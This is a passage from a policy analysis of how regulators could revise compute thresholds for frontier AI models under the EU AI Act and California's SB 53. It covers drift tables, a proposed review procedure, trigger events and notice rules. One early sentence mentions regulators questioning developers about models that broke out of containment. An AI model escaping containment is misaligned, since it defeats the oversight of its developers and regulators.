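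That panel might be well placed to prepare a new threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item of 25 November 2026, lists the panel's first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel has also contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of containment. The threshold isn't on the list, though members can suggest further topics. There appears to be no public sign that the Commission has proposed or adopted a delegated act.

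The EU has kept the same threshold for more than two years, even though it has the best legal tool for revising one of any jurisdiction described here, so lack of power can't be the reason. The critics of February 2025 and the French and German governments wanted opposite things, and both can find support in the Act. It would also be awkward for the Commission to release dozens of models from safety duties while it is questioning two leading developers about loss of control. And the Commission never has to publish a decision to leave the threshold alone, so it can delay with little consequence.

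### What a slow revision does to the number

A regulator has to choose a threshold that will be right on the day it takes effect. Suppose collecting data and drafting take six months, objections another six, and notice to developers six more. The table shows how far a threshold that was right at the start drifts over those 18 months, and how long it takes to drift by a factor of three. It uses the earlier growth rates for the largest training run and three of the efficiency estimates.

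| What the threshold should follow | Time to drift threefold | Drift after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, slowdown (1.3-fold growth a year) | 4.2 years | 1.5 times too low |
| Distance, trend (4.6-fold) | 9 months | 10 times too low |
| Distance, overshoot (6-fold) | 7 months | 15 times too low |
| Ability, efficiency gain of 3-fold a year | 12 months | 5 times too high |
| Ability, gain of 6-fold | 7 months | 15 times too high |
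| Ability, gain of 10-fold | 6 months | 32 times too high |

The regulator could allow for the drift in advance, but then it has to forecast spending. Suppose it wants a threshold at one tenth of the largest run, and the largest run now uses 5 × 10^26 operations. If it expects the trend to continue, it should set the threshold at about 4.9 × 10^26. If growth slows instead, the largest run will reach only 7.4 × 10^26, and the law will cover about 3 new models a year instead of the intended 15, assuming 15 models in each factor-of-ten band.

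If the regulator plans for a slowdown but the trend continues, it sets the threshold at 7.4 × 10^25 and the law covers about 27 new models a year. This mistake is easier to tolerate, because the surplus providers can ask for release in the EU and have only light duties in California. A regulator with this aim should plan for slow growth and raise the threshold again if growth doesn't slow.

### A working procedure

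The procedure below would suit the Commission, and most of it would also suit California's Department of Technology. Its levels and periods are starting points for debate, because no regulator has tested them yet.

A review of the threshold starts with data on models above and below it. Providers who notify the Commission already have to report their compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. For smaller models, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, can request a provider's technical documentation. Once a year, it could ask every provider with a model above a tenth of the threshold for the model's total compute, how that compute was divided between pre-training and later stages, the date pre-training began, and scores on a fixed set of tests. SB 53 gives California no similar source of data on models trained with less than 10^26 operations,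 so its Department of Technology would have to rely on public estimates or voluntary answers.

The regulator can use these reports to calculate how fast the largest run is growing and how many models and developers fall on each side of the threshold. It can also find the least compute anyone has used to match a chosen reference model, which gives a rough rate of efficiency gains. It needs records of contested cases, not just compute figures, to count the covered models that turned out not to need supervision.

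A yearly review is reasonable, and California already has one. But changing the number every year would be tiresome for developers, and small differences may only reflect errors in the estimates. The regulator could change the threshold only when the figure that serves its aim differs from the current one by at least a factor of three. Under constant distance, that would mean a change nearly every year if the trend continues, but only about every four years in a slowdown. The regulator would publish its figures and reasons after each review, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

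Some events should prompt a decision before the yearly date. Each event in the table would require the regulator to publish one within three months.

| Event | Level that forces a review | The public record |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier compute goes flat | The largest run grows less than 1.5-fold in a year | The largest known run rose from 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025 to 5 × 10^26 that July, and was still the record in September 2026 |
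| The number covered jumps | The total more than doubles in a year | Kumar and Manning forecast a rise from 7 to 24 models above 10^26 during 2026, but only from 45 to 77 above 10^25 |
| A capable model appears below the line | It matches the reference model on the fixed tests | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched Grok 4 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip rents collapse | They fall by half in a year | Rents rose in 2026 |

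Judging by public information, the first and third events have already happened. The Commission would have had to publish a decision by the end of 2025 on what DeepSeek's model meant for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another in 2026 on the apparent stall in the largest training runs.

A warning sign alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower the threshold. When frontier compute appears to stop growing, the regulator should first check declared figures to see whether the stall is real. If it is, a regulator that wants to keep the threshold a constant distance from the frontier has no reason to raise it, while one that wants the threshold to track a constant level of ability should look for models below it that are catching up. When one capable model appears below the threshold, the Commission can designate it, which is quicker than changing the threshold for everyone. If several developers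 produce such models within a year, the threshold is probably wrong. The American states can't designate individual models, so the first such model should prompt a recommendation to the legislature.

When the number of covered models jumps, the regulator should check who built the new ones. If established developers did, the regulator may just need more staff. If cheap chips have allowed many small companies to build weak models that cross the threshold, raising it or adding a second condition would make more sense. The list includes falling chip rental prices because they may give the regulator several months' warning that these companies are coming.

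The regulator should check what else depends on the threshold before changing it. In the EU, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would also raise the fallback limit for companies that modify a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25. Adding a benchmark would probably also create a new reason to notify, so providers would need to know which test to run and when.

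### Notice, and models that change sides

A higher threshold can take effect quickly, since nobody needs time to prepare for fewer duties. A lower one needs perhaps six months' notice and should apply only to models whose main pre-training run begins after the notice period, which would also keep old, weak models out of scope. The Commission already tells providers to estimate their compute before that run, so they would know which rules apply before they start.

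The exemption for earlier runs needs an end date. The European Commission acknowledges that the transition period for models from before August 2025 may still cover a "release" happening now, because a provider's later versions count as the same model. Similarly, if the threshold is lowered, a developer could start a run during the notice period and keep improving the resulting model for years without becoming subject to the new threshold. The AI Act's transition lasts two years. After a revision, one year might be enough, and the exemption could end sooner if the developer has since added, say, a third of the original compute.

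Raising the threshold creates the opposite problem, because models fall out of scope without becoming any safer. If the Commission adopted 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, it would lift the presumption from most of the models on Epoch AI's list. It could use the objection period to review the models about to fall out of scope. On the day the new threshold takes effect, it could then designate those it is still worried about.

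For the others, the full risk-management programme could stop immediately, but a legislator might still require providers to keep reporting serious incidents and protecting the parameters from theft for as long as they offer the model. The regulator would learn from incident reports that it had released a model from the full programme too early, and stolen parameters can't be recovered if it later changes its mind. The legislature would probably have to write this requirement into the law, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds by delegated act, but not the duties.
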